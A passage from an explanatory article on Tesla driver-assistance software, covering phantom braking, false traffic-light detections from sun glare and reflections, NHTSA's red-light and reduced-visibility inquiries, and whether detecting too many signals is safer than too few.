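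Complaints may also have fallen because owners got used to the slowdowns, or stopped using cruise control where they happened. The inquiry covered only two model years, so the decline is not evidence about cars built since. Still, complaints dropped from 314 in a few months to 19 in a year, so the software probably improved at least a little.

### How many of the slowdowns were for false traffic lights?

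This inquiry would have covered a slowdown for a false light, because Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control works on top of cruise control and Autosteer, and NHTSA included both. A driver who saw no signal would have reported that the car braked for nothing.

NHTSA doesn't mention traffic lights in the closing document. It says many episodes happened on fast roads in sunny weather with shadows on the road, and that some of Tesla's data coincided with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. On a flat road, a shadow lies below the horizon, where no overhead signal can be, so a detector is unlikely to mistake the shadow for a traffic light. Braking for shadows looks like a different error, in which the software mistakes a dark patch for an obstacle.

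The loss of radar can't explain the false lights of 2020 either, because Tesla's cars still had radar when owners reported the red sun and the Coop flags. Radar can't detect the colour of a lamp in any case, and the Model X that braked for a projected pedestrian in the phantom experiments also had it. The truck and moon videos date from June and July 2021, close to the change, but the earlier cases show that the error didn't depend on losing radar.

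The best evidence of a link comes from a California Model S owner's 2023 complaint to NHTSA. The owner had occasionally seen a yellow signal on the car's display during phantom braking, when there was no signal on the road. The sun was either shining from that direction or reflecting off vehicles and buildings, and the owner thought the car had mistaken it for a signal or a caution sign.

The owner noticed the yellow light only after the braking had begun. That could mean something else caused the braking, but a driver has little reason to look at the display until the car slows down, so the order is weak evidence either way.

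A reflection could last long enough to cause a false detection. Sunlight bouncing off a flat window forms a beam about as wide as the window. If the window is 1.5 metres wide and the beam meets the road at an angle of 5 degrees (both figures are invented), the car is inside the beam for 17 metres, or 0.6 seconds at 65 mph. A camera taking 36 images a second would record the glint about 21 times, so requiring two detections in a row wouldn't filter it out. The glint would fail the growth test, because the sun's reflection in flat glass is as distant as the sun and wouldn't grow as the car approached.

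The same owner's account suggests that false lights were a minor cause of needless braking. On a drive from Phoenix to Sacramento on 27 July 2023, the car braked for nothing six times. Five of those came just as it drew alongside a lorry in the next lane, and the owner couldn't explain the sixth. The owner doesn't connect the yellow light with any of them. The account covers only one car, a Model S, which was not among the 695,000 cars NHTSA was investigating.

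Another owner of a 2021 Model S complained that the car slowed dramatically at each exit on a divided highway at night. Exits often have lamps and signs, and some ramps end at a traffic signal, so the car may have mistaken a lamp or sign for a signal or responded to the ramp's signal. The software could also have been applying the ramp's lower speed limit. The owner didn't mention seeing a traffic light on the car's screen.

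It is also unknown how many of the cars could have reacted to a false light at all. When Tesla released its traffic-light feature widely in 2020, only owners who had bought Full Self-Driving could use it, whereas NHTSA collected complaints from anyone using cruise control. If cars without the feature braked for nothing as often as cars with it, false lights can't have been a major cause, but NHTSA hasn't published that comparison. Even if false lights caused only 1% of the reports, that would be about 260, many more than the cases on film.

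### Teslas that drove through red lights

NHTSA opened its inquiry into traffic violations, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It concerns cars using Full Self-Driving, and the agency began with 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those totals, which headlines repeated, cover every kind of violation. The opening document from NHTSA breaks them down as follows, with some reports counted in more than one row:

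| Alleged violation | Crash reports from Tesla | Owners' complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering or crossing into opposing lanes | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Manufacturers filed the crash reports under a standing order that requires them to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In all six red-light crashes, the car entered the junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries.

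At least some of these cars came to a complete stop, then set off while the light was still red. A car that stops for a signal has usually detected it. It might then have misidentified the colour, applied a green light meant for another lane, or identified the red light correctly and driven on anyway.

An owner's complaint filed after the inquiry opened describes the same pattern. According to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11703475* (2025), a 2026 Model Y stopped at a red light about 100 feet before a crossroads, then sped through that light and a second red light at the crossroads. The owner doesn't mention Full Self-Driving, so the case may not belong with the others.

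Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA thought the error might be repeatable. If about two dozen errors had been scattered at random over roughly 300,000 signal-controlled junctions, the chance of any two occurring at the same one would be about one in a thousand. The real chance is higher, because drivers use some junctions far more than others and a commuter can meet the same error twice. Even so, something about that junction probably misled the software, perhaps the position of its signals. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but doesn't say whether Tesla changed a map, the software or something else.

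### What NHTSA asked Tesla

The agency's questions address the uncertainties in the moon and truck cases about as closely as any public document does. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter of 3 December, raised the number of complaints from 44 to 62 and listed 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. A car at 45 mph covers 600 metres in that time, so the record should include the whole approach to the light.

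The timeline has to include how the software perceived and classified each signal, "whether the perception was accurate, and whether it conflicted with map data". Tesla must also report what the driver saw on the screen and what the car was planning to do. With those entries side by side, investigators could work out which part of the system had failed:

| Software's record of a red light | Driver's screen | Likely failure |
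|---|---|---|
| No signal | No signal | Missed detection |
| Green | Green | Wrong colour, or another lane's light |
| Red, for the car's own lane | Red | The car chose to go anyway |
| Red, for the car's own lane | Green or nothing | The display, and perhaps the planning too |

The map entry matters most when the software recorded no signal. If the map showed a signal, the car drove on despite evidence of a junction, which a system like IARA, the Brazilian research car, wouldn't do.

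NHTSA also asked how the system generally resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras, and it named Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control as part of the system under investigation. Tesla's answer could settle whether the system requires stronger evidence for a light where the map has none. The public might still learn little about the old false lights, because the violations NHTSA listed don't include slowing for a light that isn't there, and Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

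Tesla got more time to answer most of the questions. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). After that, it expected to process only ten incidents a week, and it complained that it had to answer two other large requests at the same time. In February NHTSA gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over vehicle data and video.

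In March NHTSA moved the deadline for Tesla's information on tests and software changes to 13 April and agreed that it would cover only FSD (Supervised). Tesla's answer therefore probably leaves out any record of how the company changed its traffic-light software in 2020 and 2021. Later that month NHTSA set 17 April as the final date for the crash timelines.

A preliminary evaluation is the first step towards a possible recall, according to The Star's *US probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025). As of November 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed this evaluation or moved it to the next stage.

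### When the sun hides a real signal

The low sun that produces a false red light can also stop a camera from seeing a real one. A separate NHTSA inquiry covers Full Self-Driving in glare, fog, dust and other poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software didn't detect that the cameras were impaired, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact.

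Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA doesn't report that glare hid a traffic light, and none of the crash reports it lists here appears in the red-light inquiry. But a traffic light is harder to detect than a car. At 50 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide would be 72 pixels across in an image from the 2,000-pixel camera in the earlier examples, and a 12-inch lamp would be 12 pixels across. The lamp's own light helps against a dark background but not much against the sun.

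A low sun can hide a traffic signal just when a car needs to start braking. Suppose the sun is 8 degrees up, straight down the road, and its glare hides everything within 3 degrees of it (an invented figure). A signal 5 metres above the camera disappears when the car is 57 metres away and reappears at 26 metres, 2.3 seconds later at 30 mph. If the signal stands 12 metres beyond the stop line, the car has to start braking about 42 metres from the signal to stop comfortably, while the signal is still hidden. Software could remember that the light was green when it disappeared, but the light may have changed since. If the car doesn't brake until the signal reappears, it has to brake at nearly 7 m/s² to stop at the line.

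A map would help here, as it does with any mapped signal that the car can't read. Mistaking the sun for a red light, the error that Tesla owners complained of, would also help, because the car would stop at the junction anyway. A fix that made the software ignore any red disc in the sun's position could make this case worse.

Tesla said in 2025 that a new way of processing the camera's raw signal removes the effect of glare. NHTSA doesn't know when Tesla deployed it or in which cars. According to Tesla's analysis, a separate update to the software that detects impaired cameras might have affected three of the nine crashes.

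Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document apparently called "Radar Saves Us". The document may be important for the crashes in which the software missed a vehicle, because radar could have detected the cars ahead in glare, though it couldn't have read a hidden signal. The inquiry was still active in August, when Tesla asked for more time to answer, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

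### Is it safer to detect too many lights than too few?

Levin's 2021 argument in Business Insider was that a car is arguably safer if it recognises too many traffic lights than too few. The two inquiries allow a rough test, provided that the comparison uses the same kind of report on both sides. Crash reports from Tesla don't work for this, because NHTSA selected them for being crashes. Complaints from owners are more comparable:

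| | Braking for nothing | Traffic violations with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 695,000 | 2,882,566 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 44 when the inquiry opened |
| Complaints that involved a crash | 0 | 3 |
| People injured in those crashes | 0 | 5 |

Three crashes in 44 complaints is about 7%, but with so few complaints the underlying rate could be as low as 1.4%. With no crashes in 1,182 complaints, the underlying rate for phantom braking is probably below 0.25%. Even on these cautious figures, a complaint about a traffic violation was more than five times as likely to involve a crash as one about phantom braking. That exceeds the factor of three and a half that made the lowest threshold worthwhile in the invented example at the start.

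The comparison has several weaknesses. The 44 complaints include cars that entered opposing lanes, which may be more or less dangerous than running a red light. Drivers who crash are more likely to complain, though this applies to both columns. Most of the phantom braking probably had nothing to do with traffic lights, but a sudden slowdown is equally dangerous for the driver behind whatever caused it. Phantom braking can lead to crashes, as Li Auto's rear-end collision over a billboard showed.

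The figures therefore support Levin's argument as it applies to red lights in towns. They don't support it on motorways, where there is no benefit to offset even a small risk from false lights, and most of the complaints in the phantom-braking inquiry came from fast roads.

Colour matters too, since a false green light could send a car into cross traffic. Some of the cars in the red-light inquiry stopped and then drove off, which a more sensitive detector wouldn't necessarily have prevented. If the cause was a green light meant for another lane, detecting more lights could make this error more common.

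False reds also affect the driver. Most owners who complained of phantom braking had learned to press the accelerator, and in Tesla's traffic-light feature the same press tells the car to continue past a light. A driver who has done this repeatedly at false lights might do it by habit at a real one. Neither inquiry has produced evidence of a crash caused this way, but NHTSA requested a timeline of each crash that includes the driver's use of the accelerator, so any such crash should show up in the records.
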